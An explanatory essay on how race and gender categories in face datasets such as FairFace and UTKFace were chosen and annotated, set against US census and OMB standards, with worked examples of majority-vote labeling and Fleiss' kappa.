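# How contested demographic categories become fixed in machine learning libraries

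## What demographic categories are and why machine learning uses them

A demographic taxonomy is a list of categories, such as races or genders, for sorting people. Governments have long used such lists for censuses and, more recently, for civil rights law. Software needs them too. A program that guesses someone's race from a photograph has to pick from a list that somebody wrote beforehand, although people disagree about which races exist and who belongs to them.

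Category schemes differ in how they classify a man whom most onlookers would read as Middle Eastern. *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) presents a dataset of 108,501 face photographs that has a Middle Eastern group. UTKFace, a smaller dataset of some 20,000 faces, would put him in a class that AICIP, the research group behind it, describes as "Others (like Hispanic, Latino, Middle Eastern)". The *deepface* documentation lists "middle eastern" as one of six race labels that DeepFace, a free software package for analysing faces, can return. Under the US government's rules before 2024, he counted as White.

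The same face can be labeled differently in different datasets, and the labels affect what researchers can measure. A researcher who wants to know whether a system makes more mistakes on Middle Eastern people can measure their error rate with FairFace. With UTKFace, she can only measure the error rate for "Others", which also includes Latinos and other groups. If the system does well on one of these groups and badly on another, the combined error rate won't show the difference, and she can't separate the groups using the labels alone.

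### The machine learning terms

A dataset is a collection of examples, here photographs, used to train or test a model. Its label set is the finite list of answers allowed for one attribute, and annotation is assigning one of those answers to each item. For FairFace, three paid online workers looked at each photograph, and where at least two agreed, Kärkkäinen and Joo took the shared answer as "ground truth", the field's term for labels treated as correct. That is a strong term for agreement between workers. If annotators disagree about whether a photograph shows a cat, someone can in principle check the animal, but it is much less clear what anyone could check to settle a disagreement about race.

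A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of the categories in its label set. During training, it makes a guess, compares the guess with the ground truth, and adjusts a very large set of internal numbers, called weights, so that the next guess comes closer. After training, the weights determine how the model behaves. A standard classifier has one output for each label and converts the outputs into percentages that add up to 100. So a face that fits none of the categories still has the full 100 percent divided among them, unless whoever wrote the label set included "none of these" as a label.

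Training takes time and data, so people share trained models. In *Race and Ethnicity Prediction in Keras* (2019), Sefik Ilkin Serengil, the developer of DeepFace, describes training a race classifier on FairFace and posting its pretrained weights online so that readers could skip the training. A library makes reuse easier still by packaging code that other programmers can install and call from their own programs. A programmer can get a predicted race from DeepFace with one line of code, without seeing the photographs, the annotators' disagreements or any discussion about which races to include.

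### Who decides what race someone is

Ascribed race is the race an observer assigns to a person, while self-reported race is the race that person reports. The race labels in FairFace and UTKFace are ascribed, since nobody asked the people in the photographs for their race.

Often nobody knows how the demographic categories in a dataset were assigned. The best-known dispute in algorithmic fairness concerns COMPAS, a program that scores defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high risk more often than White ones. ProPublica took each defendant's race from the records of a Florida sheriff's office. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, asked one of the journalists how the county had determined race, and he did not know. Police records can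 rest on the person's own answer, other state records or an officer's observation, and the sociologist Pamela Oliver told them that the race recorded for one person can differ between records within a single jurisdiction.

Whether self-report or ascription is the better measure depends on the question being studied. A landlord who turns away an applicant at the door acts on what he sees, so ascribed race is the better measure for a study of that landlord. Counting how many people regard themselves as Middle Eastern requires self-report. Problems arise when someone collects one kind of data and uses it as the other.

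Kärkkäinen and Joo write that race is usually defined by physical traits and ethnicity by cultural similarity, so an Asian immigrant in Latin America can be of Latino ethnicity. They add that people often use the words interchangeably. Sex refers to bodily characteristics such as chromosomes and anatomy, and gender to a person's identity and social role as a man, a woman or neither. An observer can only guess at either from how someone looks and dresses in a photograph of their face. UTKFace nonetheless has a field named "gender" with two values, 0 for male and 1 for female.

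Social scientists widely regard race as a social construction, meaning that historical events and political power produced the categories and could have produced others. Hanna and colleagues stress that race is still real, since it affects how people live. They criticize fairness research for treating race as a fixed attribute of a person, like height.

The US government has defined race inconsistently. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2019) traces how the census classified Black Americans. The 1870 and 1880 censuses had a category "mulatto" for people of mixed descent. The 1890 census added "quadroon" for those with one-fourth "black blood", the 1900 census kept only "Negro", the next two brought "mulatto" back, and the 1930 census dropped it again. A woman with one Black grandparent could have been counted in three racial categories in her lifetime. The Supreme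 Court was also inconsistent. In 1922 it refused citizenship to Takao Ozawa, who was born in Japan, on the ground that he was not Caucasian. The next year it refused citizenship to Bhagat Singh Thind, from Punjab, on the ground that he was not white, even though he did count as Caucasian.

### The US federal standard, 1977 to 2026

The present US list comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for federal statistics. OMB wrote the first version in 1977, largely because agencies needed comparable figures to enforce new civil rights laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) lists that version's four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, White) and two separate ethnic categories (Hispanic origin or not). People of mixed descent went into whichever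 category best matched their "recognition in [their] community", which is a form of ascribed race. In 1997 OMB made self-identification the preferred method, except where observation was more practical. It also split Pacific Islanders from Asians and let people mark more than one race.

The next revision, OMB's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (March 2024), merged the race and Hispanic questions into one and moved people of Middle Eastern or North African origin from the White category into their own. The seven minimum categories are now White, Black or African American, Asian, Hispanic or Latino, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, and Middle Eastern or North African. OMB calls them "sociopolitical constructs" and says they are not an attempt to define race biologically. Forms may no longer suggest that some of the seven are races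 and others ethnicities.

The case for merging the questions on race and Hispanic origin was strong. In the 2020 census, 43.5 percent of the people who identified as Hispanic or Latino, over 23 million people, either gave no race or were classified as "Some Other Race" alone. A 2015 Census Bureau test with a sample of 1.2 million housing units found that far fewer people used "Some Other Race" when there was a single question. The main objection came from Afro-Latinos, who feared that many of them would tick only "Hispanic or Latino" and no longer be counted as Black. The 2015 test found no significant drop in the Afro-Latino estimate. But in a set of interviews, about half of the participants ticked only the Hispanic box on the combined question, although they had chosen both Hispanic and Black when they signed up. OMB merged the questions anyway and listed the problem for further research.

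Deciding whom the new category should include was no easier. Many commenters wanted it to include Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese. When the 2015 test offered a Middle Eastern or North African box, 12.6 percent of Armenian respondents chose it, as did 8.0 percent of Sudanese respondents and no Somali respondents. Most Armenians still chose White, and nearly all Somalis still chose Black. In *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?*, Meguerditchian and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026) estimate that the category covered between 3.1 and 5.2 million people in 2024, depending on whether they are counted by ancestry, race or other characteristics.

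The 2024 revision was still formally in effect as of OMB's March 2026 notice, but in practice the government has been backing away from it. In September 2025, OMB declared that the revised standards "continue to be in effect" but postponed the deadlines, moving the last one from March to September 2029, as the law firm Ogletree reported. In December, NPR (2025) reported the first public confirmation, from one official, that the administration was considering not using the new categories at all. OMB's March 2026 notice gave agencies another year, until March 2027, to submit their plans and left the other deadlines unchanged.

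Then, in May 2026, the Census Bureau announced that its large yearly survey, the American Community Survey, would use the 1997 standards. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) reports that in April the Bureau was still citing its plan to introduce the newer standards in 2027. So in late 2026 the newer standards are officially in force, but the survey uses the 1997 ones.

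In September 2026 the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) proposed new limits on demographic questions, arguing that the count "should be colorblind". The plan is to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the 2030 census, according to *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026). The American Community Survey could still ask, and the Bureau could draw on existing government records. The proposal attracted more than 100,000 comments by the 2 November deadline. Supporters include the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by OMB's current director, which holds that sorting citizens by race is the foundation of "state-sanctioned racism". Civil rights groups answer that nobody can enforce anti-discrimination laws without the data. They also object that if officials fill in race from records, the government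 decides what people are instead of letting them say so themselves. That would be a shift back towards ascribed race, some thirty years after the standard moved towards self-reporting.

Other countries divide their populations differently. Brazil's census records "colour or race" in five categories: *branca* (white), *preta* (black), *parda* (brown or mixed), *amarela* (yellow, meaning of East Asian origin) and *indígena*. *Parda* was the largest group in 2022, with about 45 percent of the population, and no US federal category corresponds to it. A Brazilian statistician would learn almost nothing from the label "Latino", and the census has no separate category for Brazilians of Lebanese descent. The French census does not collect data on race.

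### Classification as infrastructure

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star gave an influential account of how lists like these work in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a study of classifications from causes of death to race under apartheid. They treat a classification as infrastructure, like plumbing or a railway gauge. People build other things on top of it and notice it mainly when it breaks down. By then it is hard to change, because everything built on it has to change as well. OMB's reasoning in 2024 fits this description. It kept most category names, including some that commenters disliked, so that figures would stay comparable over time.

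Two of their ideas are useful for software. One is the residual category, the "other" or "not elsewhere classified" for whatever the named categories leave out. Without one, a finite list of a messy subject forces some cases into categories that don't fit. The size of the residual category can also show that the list needs changing. When millions of Hispanic respondents were counted under "Some Other Race", OMB took it as a main sign that the list no longer matched how people saw themselves, and changed the list. The size of "Others" in UTKFace can't show such a mismatch, because the people in it didn't choose the label.

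Bowker and Star's other idea is torque, the twisting of a life when a classification conflicts with a person's own history. They draw on South Africa, where from 1950 the law assigned everyone a race and made housing, schooling and marriage depend on it. Sandra Laing, the daughter of two parents classified as white, looked darker than they did. In 1966, when she was ten, her school expelled her and officials reclassified her as Coloured, which made her legally a different race from her own family. A wrong label in a face dataset puts this kind of strain on someone only if people later act on the output, and the amount of strain depends on how they use it.

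### Why anyone wants the labels

Given all this, a programmer might prefer to leave race and gender out. There are two main reasons for not doing so.

One is to measure whether a system treats groups differently. Studies before FairFace had found that commercial programs for recognising gender worked better on men and on lighter faces, and nobody can discover such a gap without first sorting the test faces into groups. Kärkkäinen and Joo's measure shows where the labels enter. Write *Y* for a person's true gender according to the dataset, *Ŷ* for the model's guess and *A* for the person's demographic group. The model is even-handed in their sense if the probability of a correct guess is the same in every group. Its maximum disparity is the largest value, over all pairs of groups *j* and *k*, of

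log [ P(*Ŷ* = *Y* | *A* = *j*) / P(*Ŷ* = *Y* | *A* = *k*) ].

The disparity is about 0.085 (in natural logarithms) when accuracy is 98 percent for the best-served group and 90 percent for the worst-served, and zero when accuracy is equal for all groups. The formula takes *A* as given, so merging two groups can shrink the disparity without any change to the model.

Leaving race out of a system does not remove the need for *A*. COMPAS did not use race as an input, and ProPublica could report the gap only because the sheriff's office had recorded race. Benthall and Haynes see a dilemma. Designers who ignore race build systems that carry existing inequality forward unmeasured, but using racial categories, even for a fair purpose, helps to entrench categories that arose as a ranking of people. The first problem seems worse, at least for audits, because nobody can be made to close a gap that hasn't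 been measured. That supports having some categories but doesn't settle which ones.

The other reason is to estimate who appears in a set of images. Marketing firms and social scientists run classifiers over photographs of people, such as social media users, to learn the make-up of a population they cannot survey. Even a fairly accurate classifier can badly misestimate the size of a small group. Suppose that 1,000 photographs show 900 White and 100 Middle Eastern people, and that the classifier mistakes one in ten of each group for the other. It will label 180 faces Middle Eastern, but 90 of them will be White. The smaller the group, the more its estimated size depends on the classifier's mistakes about everyone else. Kärkkäinen and Joo warn that such over- and underestimates may have policy implications.

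## How FairFace and UTKFace chose their race and gender categories

### Why Kärkkäinen and Joo built FairFace

Most earlier face datasets consisted largely of White faces, and Kärkkäinen and Joo wanted to correct this. They cite a study that put the share of lighter-skinned faces in most large collections at around 80 percent. Researchers had usually gathered pictures from newspapers, Wikipedia and web searches, where White people appear more often, and many had picked politicians or celebrities because their details were easy to find.

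Most of FairFace's photographs come from YFCC-100M, a huge public collection of Flickr photographs. Kärkkäinen and Joo started with 7,125 faces picked at random, regardless of country, and paid workers to label them. They used those labels to estimate the racial make-up of each country's photographs, then adjusted how many they took from each country so that White faces would not dominate. Once they had enough White faces, they stopped using photographs from the United States and Europe. Researchers who balance a dataset this way have to name the racial groups at an early stage.

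Kärkkäinen and Joo tested gender classifiers on new photographs from Twitter, news outlets and protests. The classifier trained on FairFace correctly classified 94.6 percent of Middle Eastern women, compared with 73.0 percent for the one trained on UTKFace. Dataset size can't explain all of the improvement, because models trained on only 9,000 FairFace images still did better overall than models trained on the older datasets. The results are good evidence for using more varied photographs but weaker evidence for FairFace's seven race categories, since a different list might have led to an equally varied collection.

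### From the census list to seven groups

FairFace derives its race categories in one paragraph of a short section. Kärkkäinen and Joo start with what they call a commonly accepted classification from the US Census Bureau: White, Black, Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander, Native American, and Latino. They then separate out Middle Eastern people and divide Asians into East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian, which makes nine groups. They drop Pacific Islanders and Native Americans because they found very few examples, which leaves seven.

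FairFace's starting list included Latino as a race, although in 2019 the official US list still kept Latino origin separate from race. Kärkkäinen and Joo acknowledge this difference but say they consider Latino a race "which can be judged from the facial appearance". Their own example of an Asian immigrant in Latin America counts against this view. Someone in Lima whose grandparents came from Japan can be Latino by ethnicity, but an annotator looking at her photograph would probably choose East Asian.

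Other researchers have also found Latino people hard to identify by eye. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, cite Pirtle and Brown's finding that observers often perceive Hispanic and Indigenous Americans less consistently than Americans of African or European descent. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which labels people in a very large set of web images, warns that the visual cues for "Latino / Hispanic" are less clear because the term refers mainly to ethnicity. FairFace's "Latino" label is therefore best read as meaning that a person looked Latino to the annotators.

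Kärkkäinen and Joo justify the other new groups by saying that they "look clearly distinct", but elsewhere in the same paper they write that Southeast Asian and Middle Eastern faces "share similarity" with East Asian and White ones. The 2019 version also included the sentence "Race is not a discrete concept", followed by advice to define it clearly before collecting data. The version published in 2021 omits that sentence and instead mentions the subjectivity of annotators as a potential drawback. Neither version defines the groups' boundaries, so a reader can't tell whether "Indian" includes Pakistanis and Sri Lankans, or whether Moroccans and Turks count as Middle Eastern.

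The classification results in the FairFace paper don't suggest sharp boundaries between races. The comparison with UTKFace reduced the test to four races (White, Black, Asian and Indian), and the FairFace model gave the right race for 93.7 percent of White faces in FairFace but only 75.4 percent of the others. Some of those mistakes will come from blurry pictures or wrong labels, so the lower figure doesn't measure how distinct the groups are, but it is low for groups that anyone is supposed to be able to tell apart.

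Other datasets group people differently. *EDFace-Celeb-1M* (2021) describes a set of celebrity photographs with four groups (White, Black, Asian and Latino) and counts people from the Middle East and India as Asian. *TEMPER* (2026), a paper on removing demographic information from face recognition systems, puts both Middle Eastern and Hispanic faces under "Caucasian" in one of its test sets. These choices reflect method more than appearance, since *EDFace-Celeb-1M* sorted names by country and *TEMPER* fitted several datasets into four shared groups. Still, they show that looking at faces would not have led everyone to a Middle Eastern category.

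A dataset could just as reasonably divide the groups further. *On Responsible Machine Learning Datasets with Fairness, Privacy, and Regulatory Norms* (2023) lists a face dataset from the Indian Institute of Science that distinguishes North Indians from South Indians. Khan and Fu point to people from Northeast India, who are South Asian by geography, though some look East Asian to most observers. In their view, such categories refer to both geography and appearance, which often conflict.

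I think the underlying difficulty is the difference between averages and individuals.

Every face in a dataset has to be given a race label, including the many that would not stand out in either Cairo or Stockholm, even though the typical faces in the two cities may well look different.

### The groups that dropped out

Kärkkäinen and Joo left out Pacific Islanders and Native Americans because collecting enough of their faces would have been impractical. Nine equal groups in a dataset of 108,501 faces would need about 12,000 faces each. If one face in a thousand belonged to a given group, the first random sample of 7,125 would contain about seven faces from that group, and filling the group by random sampling would mean labeling about 12 million faces.

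FairFace's sampling may have worsened its shortage of Native American and Native Hawaiian faces. The paper describes adjusting the number of photographs from each country to limit White faces, but it doesn't describe a search for either missing group. The researchers also stopped using photographs from the United States, where many Native Americans and Native Hawaiians live. The US federal definition of American Indian includes the original peoples of Central and South America, so photographs from Peru or Guatemala could have supplied examples, but annotators may have labeled those faces "Latino".

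A group too small for training can still be large enough for testing. Kärkkäinen and Joo tested commercial gender classifiers on only 7,476 FairFace faces, 534 for each combination of race and gender. About 500 faces are enough to estimate an accuracy of 90 percent to within roughly three percentage points. A small test-only set of Pacific Islander faces would have been useful, even if it had made the dataset less balanced.

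Kärkkäinen and Joo call it "a strong form of discrimination" to leave Southeast Asian and Middle Eastern people out of datasets, since these are major race groups. Because the argument is limited to major groups, it doesn't apply to Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. Prioritizing larger groups is defensible when money is short, but a small group can suffer from faulty software as much as a large one. Because FairFace has no residual category, a model trained on it has to give a Samoan face one of the seven labels.

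### Why they didn't use skin color

Some researchers had avoided racial categories by sorting faces by skin color. The best-known example is the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of photographs of politicians that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used in 2018 to test commercial gender classifiers. They argued that racial labels are unstable and that skin type is more visually precise.

Kärkkäinen and Joo grant that a computer can measure skin color without subjective judgement, but they have three objections to using it. Lighting changes how skin looks in a photograph, though this matters less for official portraits than for snapshots. Skin color also varies a great deal within each group, and even in one person over time. Their main objection is that race has many dimensions while skin color, in the sense of brightness, has only one. Using the Individual Typology Angle, which is calculated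 from the skin's color values, they found that skin color could not separate East Asian from White faces in their own dataset.

FairFace's test of commercial services supports its case for labeling race, because skin color alone could not have predicted how the services' accuracy differed. Indian faces in the dataset were darker than White ones, yet Amazon's service got the gender right for 95.1 percent of Indian women and 92.3 percent of White women. Face++, a competing service, got it right for 77.0 percent of Indian women and 88.8 percent of White women.

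This is a good argument against using skin color as a stand-in for race, but it doesn't show that a list of seven races measures race well. Hanna and colleagues criticize fairness research for treating race as a single variable with a handful of values, which is how FairFace labels it. An annotator may consider eye shape, hair and skin together, but can record only one of seven categories. The 2021 version of the FairFace paper reports results by both skin color and race, which seems sensible, since each measure misses something.

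### UTKFace's race codes

UTKFace began with a different problem, how to show what a person in a photograph would look like when older or younger. *Age Progression/Regression by Conditional Adversarial Autoencoder* (Zhang, Song and Qi, 2017) describes a model for doing this that receives no race labels. One part of the model turns a face into a list of numbers meant to capture the person's individual features. The researchers attach a code for one of ten age groups, from 0–5 to 71–80, and another part turns the combination back into a picture. Changing the age code should change only the person's apparent age.

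The training set in the UTKFace paper combined about 3,000 images from two existing datasets, MORPH and CACD, with another 7,670 collected through Bing and Google using search terms such as "baby" and "teenager". These 10,670 images had labels for age and gender. The paper does not mention race labels, so it does not explain the choice of race categories.

The dataset the group released publicly is about twice as large, and its file names include a race code. According to AICIP, each name lists age, gender, race and time of collection, so a name starting with 34_1_4 labels a face as a 34-year-old woman in the class "Others". The remaining race codes are 0 for White, 1 for Black, 2 for Asian and 3 for Indian. AICIP suggests using the dataset for detecting faces, estimating age, simulating aging and locating facial landmarks, none of which requires race. Its page refers readers to the 2017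 paper, which does not explain the origin of the five codes.

Each face gets a single digit for race in the file name, so the dataset cannot record a second race or any doubt about the label. AICIP calls this attribute "ethnicity" in its description but "race" in the file name format, so it is unclear which of the two the digit represents.

UTKFace's list of races probably follows convention. Khan and Fu found that datasets for fairness research were settling on a standard set of Black, White, East Asian and South Asian, sometimes under slightly different names. They object that this set has no place for Indigenous Americans and no clear place for the hundreds of millions of people in the Middle East and North Africa. UTKFace uses much the same four categories but adds "Others", so annotators don't have to label an Iranian White or Indian. However, the added category can hide differences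 between the groups in it. In Kärkkäinen and Joo's test, Face++ correctly identified the gender of 82.2 percent of Middle Eastern women and 86.5 percent of Latino women. With UTKFace's labels, the two groups would be combined, and the result would be about 84 percent, assuming equal numbers of each.

With so little documentation, even careful users can get the scheme wrong. Kärkkäinen and Joo's overview of face datasets gives UTKFace a single category for White and Middle Eastern faces, but AICIP lists Middle Eastern people under "Others". Kärkkäinen and Joo also cite UTKFace's paper as an example of collecting pictures with search terms like "Asian boy", but the example terms Zhang and colleagues give in that paper concern age and gender, not race.

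### Two genders, with little discussion

Both datasets allow two values for gender, and neither Kärkkäinen and Joo nor Zhang and colleagues argue for that choice. Kärkkäinen and Joo ran into its limits when they tested commercial services, and left out everyone under 20 because the pictures were often too ambiguous to determine gender for certain. FairFace still has a gender label for every child.

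In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) examined the documentation of 92 image databases. Nearly all the gender labels they found amounted to male and female. One exception was a database of facial expressions whose makers marked 5 percent of faces as "unsure". PubFig, a set of photographs of public figures, had the labels "male" and "attractive woman" but none for women in general. Buolamwini and Gebru explained that they used two categories because the benchmarks and commercial systems they were evaluating already did. This makes sense for an audit, which has to compare a system's output with labels of the same kind, but it also carries the older software's categories into the datasets used to check it.

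### Earlier lists of races

FairFace and UTKFace had several predecessors, and their makers had very different ideas of which races to include.

| Dataset | Original purpose | Race categories | Reason given for the categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH | Studying how adult faces age | White, Black, Asian, Latino, Other | None |
| PubFig | Matching and searching for faces | White, Asian, Black, Indian | None |
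| 10k US Adult Faces | Studying which faces people remember | White, Black, Hispanic, East Asian, South Asian, Middle Eastern, other | Common categories in surveys of online workers |
| MS-Celeb-1M | Recognizing celebrities | Caucasian, Mongoloid, Negroid (no labels on individual images) | Said to cover all major races |
| UTKFace | Simulating aging | White, Black, Asian, Indian, Others | None |
| FairFace | Balanced training and measuring bias | White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern, Latino | Census list, appearance, number of images found |

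UTKFace's four named groups are the same as PubFig's. FairFace's list most closely resembles the one in the *10k US Adult Faces Database*, which Bainbridge, Isola and Oliva introduced in 2013 for research on memory. That database had Hispanic and Middle Eastern categories six years before FairFace, but its makers collected detailed measures for only 2,222 of its 10,168 faces. It therefore does not contradict Kärkkäinen and Joo's claim that FairFace was the first *large-scale* dataset of everyday photographs to include both groups.

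*MS-Celeb-1M* (2016) uses three terms from old racial science. Scheuerman and colleagues found no other face database that used these terms. *MS-Celeb-1M* also says that the dataset's size guarantees its diversity, but a large dataset is still skewed if its images come from a skewed source.

"Other" has also meant different things in different datasets. In MORPH it included people of mixed race. *Preliminary Studies on a Large Face Database* (2018) describes how researchers resolved inconsistent race labels for 33 people, including one labeled White in 24 images and Black in one. They used the majority label where there was one, then judged by eye, and assigned "Other" to anyone still unclear. UTKFace's "Others", by contrast, includes entire populations that have no category of their own. UTKFace took some of its images from MORPH, which had a Latino label, so its makers may have given some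 faces a vaguer label than they already had.

### How often dataset makers explain themselves

FairFace was unusually well explained for its time. Scheuerman and colleagues studied 92 databases that they found through research papers published between 2014 and 2019. In 33 of the databases, each image had a gender label, and 15 of those 33 also labeled race. For 6 of those 15, the makers described how they had assigned the race labels, and in only 3 of those 6 cases they also gave a source for the categories. For gender, they described the process for only 4 of the 33 databases and gave a source for only 2.

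Kärkkäinen and Joo explained their choice of race categories for FairFace, so readers can dispute their claim that groups "look clearly distinct". UTKFace lists its categories without giving reasons. It would be a pity if dataset makers concluded from such criticism that it is safer not to explain their choices.

Later surveys had similar findings, although none repeats the 2020 count. *About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021) examined 133 face datasets created between 1976 and 2019. Only some included demographic information about the people in them, and far fewer gave exact numbers for each group. Even datasets made to reduce bias could have very coarse categories. DiveFace, which was intended to help train unbiased face recognition, sorts people into three ethnic groups.

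Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, documented more than 200 datasets and found that researchers often didn't know what already existed. Researchers who don't know about earlier datasets can't compare their own categories with them. In 2020, the makers of the BUPT face datasets presented them as only the second resource for face analysis with race labels, although at least four others were already available, including UTKFace.

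Researchers who use the data often don't explain their categories either. Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs read 60 papers from the first three years of a leading fairness conference for *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (2023). Twenty-four of the papers used specific racial categories, in 14 different schemes. Only nine of the 24 gave a reason for their choice, and none used the exact census categories. The reasons often resembled FairFace's reason for dropping two groups. Some researchers kept the categories their data came with, and others merged small groups to get more reliable statistics.

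Whether this variety is a problem depends on what the categories are for. *Periocular Soft Biometrics* (2026), a survey of methods that infer traits such as ethnicity from the area around the eyes, reports that there is still no standard set of ethnic categories and calls for one so that results from different datasets can be compared. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* states that no objectively valid set is possible. Both can be right, because a standard such as the federal list can be useful for comparison without reflecting natural divisions. Abdu and colleagues add that different schemes may be appropriate where different groups matter. Tests of passport gates in Brazil and Malaysia should probably use different lists.

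Many researchers use a list of categories that someone else made. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025), an audit of how AI models picture healthcare workers, used FairFace partly because it has a separate category for Middle Eastern people and distinguishes East from Southeast Asians. Kärkkäinen and Joo had introduced these distinctions because the groups looked different to them.

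## How annotators' judgements become labels, and how far datasets agree

After choosing the categories, the makers of a dataset need a single label for every face, including the faces that people disagree about.

### FairFace's procedure

Kärkkäinen and Joo hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to label the faces in FairFace. Three workers judged each image, and the researchers accepted a label if at least two of them agreed. If all three gave different answers, three new workers judged the image. If those three did not agree either, the researchers discarded it.

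Kärkkäinen and Joo still considered the labels noisy, so they trained a model on them, ran it on the same images, and rechecked by hand every label that differed from the model's prediction. Their release page has one file of labels for the training images and another for the validation images, which are for testing. The page doesn't mention the workers' individual votes.

Someone who downloads the files therefore can't tell a unanimous vote from a two-to-one vote. A face that needed a second round looks the same, even if only three of its six workers chose the final label and the other three each gave a different answer. Discarding images removes the faces that fit the categories worst, so the categories look more workable than they were for all the photographs.

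Majority voting is a good way to correct occasional slips. If each of three workers recognizes a cat 90 percent of the time, at least two of them will be right about 97 percent of the time. When workers label race, however, the outvoted worker may have a different idea of who counts as Latino, and majority voting discards that disagreement along with the slips.

The rule is also lenient. If workers picked one of the seven races at random, at least two of three would agree on 39 percent of the faces, and after a second round more than 60 percent would have a label. For gender, no face can fail the rule, because three workers choosing between two answers always produce a majority.

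It is unclear whether workers chose labels themselves or confirmed suggested ones. In the 2019 version of the paper, Kärkkäinen and Joo write that workers were to "verify" race, gender and age, and in the 2021 version that they were to "annotate" them. People who confirm a suggested label will agree more often than people who choose one themselves. Neither version mentions suggested labels, so perhaps only the wording changed.

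Majority voting is the most common way to settle disagreements between annotators, according to *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025). It also describes how data-labeling companies review workers' labeling patterns and retrain them to be more consistent, which reduces disagreement before anyone counts votes. *AI-Face* (2024), which presents a large dataset of AI-generated faces, accepted majority answers and had annotators discuss the cases where everyone disagreed. Discussion lets annotators give their reasons but still ends in one label, and *AI-Face* calls its annotations "objective".

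### A worked example

Take an invented face that workers would call Latino with probability 0.5, White with probability 0.3 and Middle Eastern with probability 0.2. Assume that they answer independently. If a worker chooses a label with probability *p*, the probability that at least two of three workers choose it is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

The table shows what happens to this face, assuming that two matching answers are also enough in the second round.

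| Outcome | One worker's answer | Label after round one | Label after both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latino | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.590 |
| White | 0.30 | 0.216 | 0.255 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.20 | 0.104 | 0.123 |
| No label | – | 0.180 | 0.032 |

About 3 percent of such faces would be missing from the final dataset if two matching answers were enough in the second round, or about 15 percent if all three new workers had to agree. Kärkkäinen and Joo don't say which rule they used. Every other face gets one label, although all three workers would agree in the first round only 16 percent of the time.

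Of 1,000 faces like this one, about 590 would be labelled Latino, 255 White and 123 Middle Eastern, even though workers see all of them in the same way. A model trained on these labels would treat the three groups as clear examples of different categories, although each face's label depends on which workers happened to judge it.

The recheck could make the labels even more uniform. Since Latino is the most common label for these faces, a model might well predict it for all of them. The researchers would then recheck only the 378 faces with another label, not the 590 labelled Latino. If they changed half of those 378 labels to Latino, about 80 percent of the remaining faces would be labelled Latino, compared with 50 percent of the workers' original answers. Kärkkäinen and Joo don't report how many labels they changed, so the real effect may have been much smaller.

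The recheck catches misclicks well, because a model trained on thousands of other faces is unlikely to repeat them. It is much worse at catching a habit that most of the workers share. The model learns the habit from the labels, so its predictions match them and nobody looks at those images again. Joo later studied a similar problem in labels for facial expressions. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (Chen and Joo, 2021) warns against assuming that human annotations are an unbiased gold standard.

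### UTKFace and the DEX algorithm

UTKFace's documentation is much shorter. AICIP states in one sentence that age, gender and race were "estimated through the DEX algorithm" and then double-checked by "a human annotator".

Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool (2015) introduced DEX (Deep EXpectation), a method for estimating how old a person looks in a photograph. They trained it partly on half a million pictures of celebrities from IMDb and Wikipedia. The model assigns a probability to each age from 0 to 100, and its estimate is the average of those ages weighted by probability. The celebrity pictures came with names, dates of birth and gender, but no race labels. The researchers also released a model that predicts gender, but none that predicts race.

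It is unclear how DEX estimated race for UTKFace, or whether it did. AICIP may have retrained the network on faces with race labels, some of which could have come from MORPH, one of UTKFace's sources. Or the sentence may be loosely worded, and DEX supplied the age and gender while a person added the race. Neither AICIP's page nor the 2017 paper resolves this. In the paper, Zhang and colleagues describe only how they got the age and gender of their web images, from captions or a different age estimator.

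DEX can't be the source of all the age labels in UTKFace either, because they go up to 116 and the DEX model can't return an age above 100. At least the labels above 100 must have come from somewhere else, perhaps captions or the human check.

The human check is hard to evaluate. "A human annotator" could mean that one person checked all of the 20,000 or so images, or that different people checked different images. AICIP describes only one human judgement per face, so nobody can calculate how often people would have agreed on UTKFace's race labels. If the annotator saw the computer's estimate first, it probably influenced their answer. AICIP doesn't report how often the annotator overruled the estimate.

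AICIP asks users to report anything inaccurate. A wrong age can be corrected with a date of birth, but a user who thinks a Turkish woman labeled White belongs under "Others" has no definition to cite.

### How often annotators agree

Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for the matches that would happen by chance. The version called Fleiss' kappa allows for more than two raters. Suppose that *n* raters each label *N* faces, and that *n*ᵢⱼ of them put face *i* in category *j*. Agreement on that face is the share of pairs of raters who gave the same answer:

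*P*ᵢ = Σⱼ *n*ᵢⱼ(*n*ᵢⱼ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)].

With three raters, this is 1 if they all agree, 1/3 if two agree and 0 if none do. The average over all faces is *P̄*. To estimate chance agreement, take the share *p*ⱼ of all answers that fall in category *j*, and add up the squares: *P*ₑ = Σⱼ *p*ⱼ². Then

κ = (*P̄* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

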